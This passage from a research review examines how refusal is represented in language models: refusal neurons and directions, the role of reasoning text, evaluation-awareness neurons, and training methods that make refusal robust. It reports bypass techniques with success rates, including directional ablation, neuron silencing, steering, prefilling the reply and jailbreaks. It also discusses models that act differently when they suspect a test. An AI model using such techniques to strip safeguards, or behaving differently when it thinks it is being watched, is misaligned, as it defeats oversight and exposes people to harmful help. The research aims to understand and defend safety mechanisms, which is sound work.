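Most of the evidence about refusal neurons comes from models that answer without reasoning first. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) tested Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched off. Methods that choose neurons by the first words of a reply may not work on models that reason first. *First Token Matters* (2026) found that, in the late layers, "Okay" becomes the most likely first token of the reasoning and typical refusal words become less likely, whether or not the model goes on to refuse. A refusal logit gap measured at that token would probably be a poor predictor of whether the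 final answer is a refusal.

### How much the reasoning text matters

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi tested four open-weight models on 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts. For each prompt, they sampled five chains of thought and five answers after each, then scored every answer for harmful compliance from 0 to 1. If the chain of thought affects compliance, answers that follow the same one should have more similar scores than all 25 answers to the prompt. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which was trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning, the average standard deviation of the scores was 0.212 over all 25 answers and 0.108 within each group of five. In GPT-OSS-20B, the corresponding figures were 0.045 and 0.003.

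These averages make the effect of the reasoning look larger than it is. If 24 answers score 0 and one scores 1 by chance, the standard deviation is 0.196 over all 25 answers but averages only 0.08 within the five groups, because four of the groups have no spread. The spread shrinks by 59% even though the reasoning made no difference.

Individual prompts give better evidence. For one prompt, the DeepSeek model's five chains of thought led to average scores of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, with no variation among the ten answers sampled after each. This pattern is very unlikely to arise by chance. Yamaguchi and colleagues found at least 32 prompts with a similar pattern in both the DeepSeek model and GPT-OSS-20B.

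They then cut the reasoning on these prompts after each sentence and let the model continue from there. In the DeepSeek model, the first sentence often determined whether the model refused, and two opening sentences with almost the same meaning could lead to consistent refusal in one case and consistent compliance in the other. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became fixed more gradually. That model was explicitly trained to reason about safety rules, which may explain the difference, but it is also more than twice as large.

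### Steering with the reasoning fixed, removed or rewritten

*Beyond a Single Direction*, published in May 2026, separates the two factors with additive steering. Yang, Meier and colleagues tested the same DeepSeek model on 100 harmful prompts that it refused without steering. They computed a difference in means at the end of the prompt, subtracted it at every token position in one layer, and varied what happened to the reasoning.

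| Reasoning | Steering while the model answers | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0% |
| Original, kept fixed | Yes | 39% |
| Removed | Yes | 70% |
| Rewritten under steering | Yes | 94% |
| Rewritten under steering, then reused | No | 48% |

With the original reasoning in place, a direction computed at the end of the reasoning did about as well, at 43%.

Steering the activations alone changed 39 answers, and replacing the text alone changed 48. Even if these were all different prompts, they would add up to only 87, so at least seven of the 94 prompts needed both changes. (This assumes that the same steering set-up produced all three figures. Results varied between layers, and the reported rates seem to be the best ones.)

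Yang and colleagues conclude that the text of the chain of thought and the activations carry parallel signals for refusal. The two aren't fully separate, since text affects the answer only through the activations it produces. But the text remains after steering stops, and the model computes new activations from it. On about half of the prompts, a compliant chain of thought is enough to make the model comply without steering.

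They also interpret the rise from 39% to 70% as evidence that the original reasoning counteracts steering. This is plausible, but they report no run with the reasoning removed and no steering, so removing the reasoning could account for some of the rise. Other studies suggest that removing it would have the opposite effect. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found that cutting the reasoning short made reasoning models with poor safety scores refuse more often. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) identifies attention heads that focus on an empty reasoning section and support refusal. If the DeepSeek model behaves the same way, the original reasoning may counteract steering even more than the 31-point rise suggests.

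The experiment doesn't show that reasoning favours refusal in general. Yang and colleagues chose prompts that the model refused after reasoning, so its original reasoning was likely to support refusal. They noticed that steered reasoning left out ethical objections found in the unsteered reasoning, but they didn't check this across all the prompts or test whether deleting the objections changes the answer. All the results come from one model with 8 billion parameters.

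A similar pattern appears outside refusal, when models choose whether to call an external tool, such as a search engine, or answer without one. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found that a simple classifier could predict this choice from a model's activations before the model had written any reasoning. The classifier scored above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Steering along the corresponding direction had a larger effect when the model reasoned. In Qwen3-4B, on one benchmark and at the highest strength, steering against tool use stopped 49% of calls with reasoning and 18% without. Steering toward tool use induced calls in 62% of cases with reasoning and 29% without. After steering, the model's reasoning often justified the new choice.

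An early signal and an influential chain of thought are compatible, because the signal can shape the text, which then affects the answer. Generated text can also weaken an intervention. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), models steered off topic sometimes correct themselves partway through a reply, which reduces the effect of steering but doesn't remove it.

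### Ablation and the end of the reasoning

Yamaguchi and colleagues also tried directional ablation, letting the model write new reasoning. They computed one refusal direction from the last tokens of the prompt and another from the reasoning, and tested each on 487 new prompts. They counted a prompt as refused if its average compliance score was below 0.4.

| Model | No intervention | Prompt direction ablated | Reasoning direction ablated |
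|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7% | 10.1% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% | 7.0% | 3.5% |

These falls are large, but ablation worked less well on 24 prompts that all four models had always refused. Average compliance scores on those prompts ranged from 0.29 to 0.89, depending on the model and the direction. Ablation also typically lowered scores on reasoning benchmarks by 5% to 30% of their original value, but it hardly changed MMLU scores in most of the chat models that Arditi and colleagues tested. The two directions generally have low cosine similarity, which suggests that more than one direction contributes to refusal in these models.

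Refusal may depend separately on the switch from reasoning to answering. Yin and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate, from the activations at each token, how likely the model was to refuse. In several models with poor safety scores, this estimate stayed high during the reasoning and dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. They traced the drop to a small group of attention heads, and ablating 3% of these heads brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%.

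The high estimates during the reasoning are hard to interpret. The classifier learned from refusals of harmful prompts and answers to ordinary ones, so it may partly detect harmful subject matter rather than an intention to refuse. The ablation is stronger evidence that these heads suppress refusal. It is also another case where changing a few units has a large effect, although these units are heads rather than neurons.

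### Neurons linked to remarks about being tested

A reasoning model sometimes writes that a request may be a test. Feng and colleagues looked for the neurons responsible for such remarks in QwQ-32B. They compared activations in 147 sentences containing one with activations in the rest of the same reasoning, and ranked neurons by the standardised difference. Only three of the 147 sentences explicitly mentioned refusing, so the search didn't directly target refusal. They then held the top neurons at the average activation they had outside the remarks.

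Fixing 5,000 neurons almost eliminated the remarks but also reduced refusals. Over three runs of SorryBench's 440 prompts, the refusal rate was 59.7% without intervention, 56.6% with 5,000 neurons fixed, 54.0% with 10,000 and 50.4% with 20,000.

The missing remarks can't fully explain the drop in refusal. Feng and colleagues looked separately at prompts where the model made no such remark with or without the intervention. Fixing 30,000 neurons still lowered refusal on these prompts from 56.5% to 46.4%, while fixing random neurons in the same layers lowered it only to 54.5%.

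The result for 5,000 neurons is much weaker. Fixing them lowered refusal by 3.1 points on the same kind of prompt, but the reported differences imply that fixing random neurons lowered it by 1.7 points, so more than half of the fall could come from general disturbance. The selected neurons clearly had a larger effect than random ones only when 10,000 or more were fixed.

Feng and colleagues also compared their edit with steering away from a test-awareness direction. Hua et al. (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, had used such steering to make a model behave in tests as it would in normal use. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks that involve tools, steering QwQ-32B lowered its refusal rate from 31.0% to 23.1%, but its rate of remarks about being tested fell only from 14.0% to 11.0%. Fixing 10,000 neurons lowered the refusal rate to a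 similar 22.3% and the rate of remarks to 1.5%. Steering may therefore affect refusal directly, so a fall in refusal after steering is poor evidence that the model had been refusing because it suspected a test.

### Keeping the component along the refusal direction

To separate the two effects, Feng and colleagues changed what the neuron edit does to each MLP layer's output. Let $o$ be the layer's normal output and $S$ the selected neurons in that layer. Moving each neuron from its activation $a_j$ to the reference value $m_j$ changes the output by $\Delta$. The new edit adds only the part of $\Delta$ that is perpendicular to the unit refusal direction $\hat r$:

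$$\Delta=\sum_{j\in S}(m_j-a_j)\,w_j,\qquad u=o+(I-\hat r\hat r^{\top})\,\Delta.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and $u$ is the output the layer adds to the residual stream. The formula applies directional ablation to the change in this output instead of to the whole stream. If $\hat r=(1,0)$ and the plain edit changes the output by $(-2,-3)$, the new edit changes it by $(0,-3)$.

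The new edit suppressed the remarks about as well as the plain one and restored part of the lost refusal. Let $\rho_A$, $\rho_B$ and $\rho_C$ be the refusal rates with no edit, with the plain edit and with the new edit. Then

$$\rho_B-\rho_A=(\rho_C-\rho_A)+(\rho_B-\rho_C).$$

The two edits differ only in the component along the refusal direction, so the last term is that component's effect. Feng and colleagues split the other term by whether the unedited model had made a remark. The table gives each part's share of the fall on SorryBench, with 95% intervals in brackets.

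| Neurons fixed | Fall in refusal | Runs with a remark | Runs without a remark | Component along the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.1 points | 10% (−9 to 31) | 39% (−7 to 87) | 51% (0 to 97) |
| 10,000 | 5.7 points | 4% (−6 to 12) | 39% (16 to 62) | 57% (35 to 83) |
| 20,000 | 9.3 points | 5% (−2 to 11) | 47% (32 to 63) | 48% (31 to 64) |

About half of the fall comes from the component along the refusal direction. With 5,000 neurons, that half is only about 21 of 1,320 answers, and the interval is too wide for the estimate to mean much. The evidence is firmer for larger sets of neurons.

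Neurons chosen for one property can therefore also contribute to another. Fixing a neuron changes everything it writes, and a direction can help identify the part that affects refusal. That part may come mainly from a small minority of the 5,000 neurons, since only about 0.6% of them have write vectors that align strongly with the refusal direction.

Feng and colleagues conclude that the remarks explain only 4% to 10% of the fall, but the share is low partly because the remarks are rare. They appeared in 108 of the 1,320 unedited runs, or 8%, so these runs contributed to the fall roughly in proportion to their number. The share could be larger on a benchmark that prompts more remarks.

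Different kinds of remark may also have opposite effects. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often after remarks about tests of ability than after remarks about tests of safety. Feng and colleagues' category covers both kinds, so the two effects could partly cancel out. However, these are correlations, and the kind of remark may just reflect how the model was already treating the request.

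In another test, Feng and colleagues kept the reasoning up to the end of the first remark and held the neurons fixed only after that point. Refusal stayed within 2.2 points of its original 96%. They consider the test inconclusive because refusal was already near its ceiling, but it could still have fallen a long way from 96%. We would expect this result if the text already written kept the model refusing. Alternatively, the model may refuse these prompts so firmly that the edit makes little difference.

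### The unexplained half

Apart from the small share linked to remarks, the fall could come from a weaker unspoken awareness of being tested. Feng and colleagues treat 39% to 47% as an upper bound on this effect, because other internal changes could also contribute.

Some of the rest may still involve refusal directions. Feng and colleagues applied their edit throughout the reasoning but preserved only directions computed at the end of the prompt. The models that Yamaguchi and colleagues studied seem to have a different refusal direction during their reasoning. If QwQ-32B does too, the edit would not preserve it.

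The equation also protects only the edited neurons' direct effect. Later layers may still write less along the refusal direction, and the new edit doesn't correct for that.

The preserved half also may not be entirely refusal. Feng and colleagues used a separate direction for each of the 64 layers and didn't check each one by ablating or adding it alone. Inaccurate directions could make the edit restore too little refusal, and directions that also represent harmful subject matter could make it restore more than refusal. With a single direction from layer 44 in every layer, the estimated share was 35% in one case and 55% in another, so "about half" is approximate. A useful control would preserve an equally large part of $\Delta$ along a direction unrelated to refusal.

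### Whether 5,000 neurons is a sparse set

QwQ-32B has 1,769,472 neurons, with 27,648 in each of its 64 layers. The set of 5,000 neurons is 0.28% of these, or about 78 per layer on average, and the set of 20,000 is 1.1%. The smaller set's share is nearly three times the share that Herring and colleagues silenced and about 20 times the share in Liu and colleagues' set of 50.

An even smaller set of neurons has most of the effect on the remarks. On another benchmark, fixing 1,000 neurons (0.06%) lowered the rate at which QwQ-32B showed awareness of a safety test from 18.7% to 2.7%. On the SorryBench prompts without remarks, fixing the same number lowered refusal by only 0.1 points, and fixing more neurons lowered it further. The effect on refusal therefore seems to be spread over many neurons, each with little influence. Even fixing 20,000 neurons lowered refusal by less than ten points, which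 is no evidence that a few neurons control refusal in QwQ-32B. But Feng and colleagues chose these neurons for their link to the remarks, and a search aimed at refusal might find a smaller set with a larger effect.

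## What safety training does to the neurons behind refusal

Most experiments so far edit models that have already been trained, so they don't show how particular neurons came to affect refusal. Safety training could build new neurons, change how strongly existing ones respond, or connect an existing signal to the words of a refusal. Comparisons of models before and after training suggest that it reuses existing neurons, but the main study used a training method that was very unlikely to give any other result. There is better evidence that training affects how concentrated refusal is in a few neurons or one direction. Extra training can make a model keep refusing after an experimenter silences those neurons or ablates that direction.

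### Copying activations from a safer model

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Llama-2-7b, Mistral-7b and Gemma-7b on ordinary conversations, then trained them on human preferences for harmless answers. For each base model, this gave them an instruction-tuned model and a safety-trained model with matching neurons.

To find the neurons that had changed, they let the instruction-tuned model answer a set of prompts and ran both models over the same text. The change score of neuron $j$ is

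$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(a_j^{\mathrm{safe}}(t)-a_j^{\mathrm{inst}}(t)\big)^2},$$

where $T$ is the total number of reply tokens and the two activations come from the safety-trained and instruction-tuned models. Squaring keeps opposite changes from cancelling. If a neuron's activation rises by 2 on half of the tokens and falls by 2 on the rest, its average change is zero but its score is 2.

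They then tested the highest-scoring neurons with a procedure they call dynamic activation patching. For each new token, they run the safety-trained model on the text so far and record the activations of these neurons. They run the less safe model on the same text with those values in place of its own, add the token it picks to the text, and repeat. The safety-trained model therefore influences every token of the reply, but only through these neurons.

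A separate model scored how harmful the replies were. The replies became gradually safer as Chen and colleagues copied more neurons. The researchers settled on 20,000, which is 5.7% of the neurons in Llama-2-7b, 4.4% in Mistral-7b and 2.9% in Gemma-7b. Copying 20,000 random neurons from the same layers had no effect. The researchers report that copying the selected neurons recovers over 90% of the safety-trained model's performance.

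That figure seems to compare the scores themselves. A stricter measure is the share of the improvement from safety training that the copied activations restore. The next table gives this share, calculated from the published scores, for four sets of harmful prompts.

| Model | BeaverTails | RedTeam | HarmBench | JailBreakLLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 102% | 104% | 81% | 80% |
| Mistral-7b | 97% | 87% | 82% | 74% |
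| Gemma-7b | 81% | 67% | 71% | 77% |

The share is at least two thirds in all 12 cases, though it exceeds 90% in only three. That is still a large effect for a few per cent of the neurons. Copying the activations into the base models also helped, closing about two thirds of the gap between each base model and its safety-trained version on BeaverTails.

### Why rescaling favours this result

Chen and colleagues trained with (IA)³, which multiplies each neuron's activation by a learned factor and leaves the original weights unchanged. This was a good choice because every neuron keeps its write vector, so neuron $j$ means the same thing in both models and its activation can be meaningfully copied from one to the other.

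But rescaling can't create a neuron that responds to a new pattern or writes a new vector. Chen and colleagues conclude that the base model already contains the safety neurons and that training makes use of them, but their method allowed few other conclusions. They acknowledge that they don't know what happens when training can change all the weights.

Rescaling also guarantees that the two models differ only through their MLP neurons, so copying every neuron's activation would have reproduced the safety-trained model exactly. The experiment shows that copying a few per cent of the neurons is nearly enough, provided they are not chosen at random.

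The change score also favours neurons with large activations. Multiplying by 1.1 changes an activation of 10 by 1, but an activation of 0.1 by only 0.01. This may partly explain why five training runs with different random seeds gave lists of neurons that overlapped by more than 95%.

Even with these limits, reuse is plausible. Liu and colleagues found that the weights of their 50 refusal neurons hardly differed between the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B, whose developers presumably did not restrict training to rescaling. The neurons' contribution is less clear. Chen and colleagues found that the write vectors of their top neurons promote groups such as food words, conjunctions and closing brackets, but none related to safety. Each activation copied from the safer model also depends on everything that model computed before it, so the selected neurons may pass on a difference that arises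 elsewhere.

A revised version of the paper, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, appeared at NeurIPS in 2025 and keeps the estimate of about 5%. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* uses another search method and reports that safety neurons make up less than 1% of all parameters and are mostly in attention layers. Chen and colleagues could not have found the neurons in attention layers, because they looked only at MLP neurons and trained only the MLP layers.

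### Neurons shared with helpfulness

Safety training often makes a model less helpful, an effect known as the alignment tax. To look for its cause, Chen and colleagues trained more models on other kinds of preference and ranked the neurons that changed in each. The rankings for safety and helpfulness were highly correlated. The rankings for reasoning and extracting information were much less similar to either, so a general bias towards neurons with large activations can't fully explain the overlap between safety and helpfulness.

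They then took about 15,000 neurons that appeared on both the safety and the helpfulness lists and copied their activations between the two trained models. In Llama-2-7b, giving the safety-trained model the helpfulness activations raised its helpfulness score by 9.3 and its harm score by 9.7. Giving the helpfulness-trained model the safety activations lowered its harm score by 12.9 and its helpfulness score by 3.5. Scores for the other two models changed in the same directions.

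Chen and colleagues conclude that the tax arises because safety and helpfulness require different activations from the same neurons. The swaps show that the shared neurons can move a model toward either safety or helpfulness. But part of the conflict may come from the scoring, because a refusal is usually safe and seldom helpful, whichever neurons produce it. Shared neurons would also help explain why edits that increase refusal so often make models refuse harmless requests.

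### Protecting the units that safety depends on

If safety depends on a small set of units, protecting that set might keep later training from eroding safety. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried this with Llama 2 chat models in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. Their units are individual weights (single entries in weight matrices), though they call them neurons. They estimated how much each weight mattered for refusing harmful prompts and for following ordinary instructions, then selected those that mattered only for refusing.

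When Wei and colleagues removed less than 3% of the model's weights, the share of harmful prompts that drew no stock refusal rose from zero to more than 90%. They describe the model's general ability as largely unaffected, but their threshold was generous. Average accuracy on six tests started at 58% and only had to stay above 50%. Guessing would score about 37.5%, since three of the tests have two options per question and three have four. An edited model could therefore lose nearly 40% of its margin over guessing and still pass.

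Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusal. After fine-tuning on 100 examples of ordinary instructions, the model failed to refuse 94% of harmful prompts. Freezing the 48% of weights most relevant to safety during this fine-tuning made no difference, and freezing 67% lowered the failure rate only to 89%. Freezing helped noticeably only when the fine-tuning was very light. With ten examples, freezing 67% lowered the failure rate from 53% to 23%.

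Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning opens new pathways around the original safety mechanism. A simpler possibility is that fine-tuning changes the unfrozen weights in earlier layers, which changes the inputs to the frozen weights. A frozen weight of 2 that normally receives an input of 3 contributes 6, but if fine-tuning lowers the input to 0.5, it contributes only 1. Under either explanation, fine-tuning can erode refusal without altering the weights that refusal depends on, so the small number of those weights can't be the main reason fine-tuning erodes it so easily.

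### How the first word of a refusal may shape the direction

The repetitive openings of refusals may help explain why safety training places so much of refusal along a single direction. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, August 2026) tested this idea on OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct, a 1-billion-parameter model whose developers also released checkpoints from earlier stages of training.

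The argument starts with a single training example. Suppose the correct reply to a harmful prompt begins with token $r$. If $h$ is the model's final vector before it picks the first token, training pushes $h$ in the direction

$$w_r-\sum_k p_k\,w_k.$$

Here $w_k$ is the output vector of token $k$, which the model compares with $h$ to score that token, and $p_k$ is the probability the model currently gives it. If every refusal in the training data begins with "I", the push for every harmful prompt contains the same vector $w_r$, so the pushes point in similar directions whether the prompt is about weapons or fraud.

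Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank. Put the pushes in the rows of a matrix $M$ with singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$, which measure how much of the matrix lies along each of its main directions. Then

$$\mathrm{sr}(M)=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

The stable rank is 1 if all rows lie along one line and $N$ if there are $N$ perpendicular rows of equal length. The matrix that records each refusal's first token has a stable rank equal to one divided by the share of the most common token. This is 1 if all refusals begin with "I", 2 if half of them do, and 8 if they are split evenly among eight first tokens.

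The pushes on the final vector also have to affect the middle layers, where ablating the refusal direction works best. Labunets paired 80 harmful prompts with refusals that used between one and 16 different openings, and calculated the gradients in earlier layers. Overall, the gradients had a higher stable rank when there were more openings, and the rank at layer 7 was 1.9 to 2.5 times that at the last layer. The variety in the openings therefore persists as the gradients pass back through the network.

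In the finished model, the activation changes from one simulated training step resembled the refusal direction. Steps towards a refusal moved activations along it, while steps towards random English words moved them in the opposite direction. Across 60 prompts, both the changes and the model's own responses to harmful prompts had stable ranks of only about 1 to 3. At layer 7, the main axis of the changes had an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction, compared with about 0.02 for random vectors in 2,048 dimensions.

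These measurements estimate what one more training step would do to a trained model, so they don't show how the direction first formed. The released checkpoints give some evidence about that. The base model refused very little, and ablating the difference-in-means direction had almost no effect. After the first stage of fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all test prompts, and ablation removed some of those refusals. Through the later stages, the direction stayed closely aligned with its final version, but ablating it became more effective.

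### More varied openings

Labunets also retrained the model on 40 harmless chemistry questions paired with refusals that had 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens. Each version trained until it refused at least 60% of the time. With more first tokens, the stable rank in the middle and later layers increased, and ablating a single direction removed fewer refusals.

This is the most direct evidence that the wording of the training data affects how concentrated refusal is, but it comes from a small experiment. The model could already refuse, so a common opening such as "I" may have let it use its existing refusal direction, while rarer ones forced it to learn something separate. The versions also reached 60% after different numbers of steps, and the effect of ablation was largest during a narrow part of training. Labunets ablated only one direction at a time, so a refusal spread over three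 directions might still disappear if all three were ablated. Labunets also warns that varied refusals are unlikely to be a complete defence.

### Training a model to refuse without its usual neurons

Several groups have tried to spread refusal across more of the network by training with the parts it depends on disabled. *SafeNeuron*, from February 2026, applies this approach to neurons. It identifies the neurons most closely linked to safety, then aims to redistribute safety across the rest of the network so that attacks on a small set of neurons no longer bypass it.

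According to *Mask2Shield* (2026), SafeNeuron's search scores each neuron on how well its activation separates harmful from harmless prompts, and on the size and direction of the change in its average activation. Using both scores avoids the weakness of ranking by the raw difference alone. SafeNeuron's developers report improved robustness, but the search adds a step that ordinary preference training doesn't need.

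*Mask2Shield* turns off safety neurons whenever the model trains on a harmful prompt, and rewards the model for refusing anyway. *NeuronGuard* (2026) does something similar but searches for the safety neurons again at regular intervals, because a list made before training soon goes out of date as the weights change.

*Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) uses a fixed list of neurons, ranked by how differently they respond to pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with nearly the same wording. The method silences the top-ranked neurons, trains the model to prefer safe replies, silences the next group, and continues until the whole list is off. It then switches all the neurons back on. The finished model can refuse through its original neurons and through whatever it learned to use without them.

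Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested whether this worked by attacking the trained models in three ways. They repeated the search and silenced the neurons it now found, used a second published search based on linear classifiers, and ablated the refusal direction. Scores range from 0 (no harmful help) to 1 (specific and convincing harmful help), and each cell gives the score before and after the new training.

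| Model | Neurons from the first search silenced | Neurons from the second search silenced | Direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.50 → 0.05 | 0.80 → 0.08 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.84 → 0.03 | 0.75 → 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.79 → 0.37 | 0.57 → 0.30 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.89 → 0.44 | 0.70 → 0.09 |

All the scores fell, but the second search still found effective neurons in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. Tripling the number of neurons the first search could silence raised the scores in the left-hand column only to between 0.25 and 0.39.

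In Gemma-2-2B, the full method lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.23. In two controls, preference training with no neurons silenced lowered it to 0.52, and training with the same number of random neurons silenced lowered it to 0.50. So the extra training accounted for a little under half of the improvement, and the rest depended on silencing the right neurons. Silencing those neurons all at the start instead of gradually lowered the score only to 0.38.

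The measured side effects are fairly small. The largest drops on general tests were 3.7 points on a set of science questions, in Llama-3-8B, and 3.2 points on MMLU, in Llama-3.2-3B. TruthfulQA scores rose by 9 to 14 points, whereas directional ablation lowers them. The refusal rate on 100 harmless prompts that sound dangerous changed by between −4 and +2 points, but this is less reassuring than it looks because the training data included 150 other prompts from the same benchmark. Training also requires enough memory for a second, frozen copy of the model.

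### Training a model to refuse without its usual directions

In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) disable directions instead of neurons. In engineering, a fail-closed system blocks access when a part breaks. They regard ordinary refusal as fail-open because removing one direction is often enough to make a model comply.

Their method works in rounds. In each round they search for a direction that controls refusal, add it to a list, and train the model to refuse harmful prompts while every direction on the list is ablated. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the listed directions, the ablation is

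$$x' = x-QQ^{\top}x.$$

With one direction, this is ordinary directional ablation. On harmless prompts, the method ablates nothing, and training penalises any difference from the original model's replies.

After ten rounds, Coalson and Hong chose the best checkpoint of each of five models and tried six jailbreak methods on it. The average rate of harmful answers fell from 28.4% to 1.6%. The best rival defence lowered it to 2.1%, not a statistically significant difference from 1.6%. The new models also withstood a direct attack on the refusal direction. In Llama-3-8B, ablating the difference in means produced harmful answers to 92% of prompts before the new training and to none afterwards.

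The best evidence that the rounds make a difference comes from comparing two training procedures. In one, Coalson and Hong ablated only the newest direction in each round, so the model could keep using the older ones. Both procedures produced several directions that could induce refusal when added. When they ablated all ten directions in Llama-3-8B, the model trained in the usual way gave harmful answers to 1% of prompts, while the model trained with only the newest direction ablated did so for 97%. The same number of rounds on similar data can therefore leave refusal either dependent on those directions or largely independent of them.

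The ten directions are not necessarily ten working routes to refusal. The last five were almost absent from the model's activations on harmful prompts, and when directions were added one at a time, only five of the ten reduced compliance with harmless requests below 80%. A new search in the finished model also found a single direction whose ablation produced harmful answers to 17% of prompts, many more than ablating the ten old directions did. The model's remaining refusals therefore rely partly on something outside those ten directions, and some of it is still concentrated enough that ablating one direction affects it.

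Training against directions also made neuron-level edits harder. Coalson and Hong repeated the search that Wei and colleagues used. In three of the four original models, edits that lowered general accuracy by less than 8% were enough to prevent refusal on at least 85% of harmful prompts. After the new training, edits that reached 85% lowered accuracy by about 19%. These rates come from phrase matching, which may have counted broken text as compliance, so the retrained models may be even more robust than they appear.

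The main drawback was that the models refused more harmless requests. On 50 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the share Gemma-2-9B answered fell from 100% to 76%, and the share Llama-2-7B answered fell from 72% to 46%. The other three models changed by between −10 and +2 points. General accuracy fell by less than one point in every model. Each training step took about twice as much computation as in ordinary fine-tuning.

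The retrained Llama-3-8B resisted the ablation of all ten directions, but it was still vulnerable to an attacker who can write the first few words of its reply. The model may then continue from those words, and it gave harmful answers to 84% to 88% of prompts under this attack. Even when spread over more directions, refusal evidently still depends on the opening words of the reply, where much of refusal training takes place.

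### More spread out, or only stronger

A model that keeps refusing after an edit may have spread refusal over more neurons, or it may refuse more strongly. Suppose a model refuses whenever its projection onto the refusal direction is above 6. A harmful prompt gives a projection of 10, of which a few neurons supply 4.5. Silencing them leaves 5.5, and the model complies. If extra training doubles every contribution, the projection is 20 and the same neurons supply 9. Silencing them leaves 11, so the model refuses, although those neurons still supply 45% of the total.

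Some of the results look like this kind of general strengthening. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's training lowered the average success of ten prompt-based jailbreaks from 42–69% to 13–33%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. Their method also switches the original neurons back on at the end, which adds their effect to that of the new ones, so it should strengthen refusal even if it also spreads refusal more widely. They acknowledge that they did not measure how widely refusal is spread.

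However, strength alone doesn't explain the control results. Silencing safety neurons during training worked much better than silencing random ones, and ablating all the old directions worked much better than ablating only the newest. The choice of which parts to disable probably wouldn't have mattered so much unless the model had learned to rely more on other parts.

Further training of the same network can reduce this concentration, so it isn't a fixed property of these models. That doesn't prove that ordinary safety training caused it. Pretraining might leave one pathway from recognising harm to refusing, which the first refusal examples then strengthen. Testing the OLMo base model can't settle this, because it refuses too rarely for ablation to have much effect. Similarly, we learned little from silencing neurons in most of the base models that Herring and colleagues tested.

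It is also unclear whether the retrained models built new routes to refusal or strengthened existing ones. Wollschläger and colleagues found several independent refusal directions in ordinary chat models, and Eswar and colleagues installed refusal by deleting either of two mostly different sets of rows. After normal training, a model may therefore already have some of the components of a more distributed refusal, even if it depends mainly on one of them.
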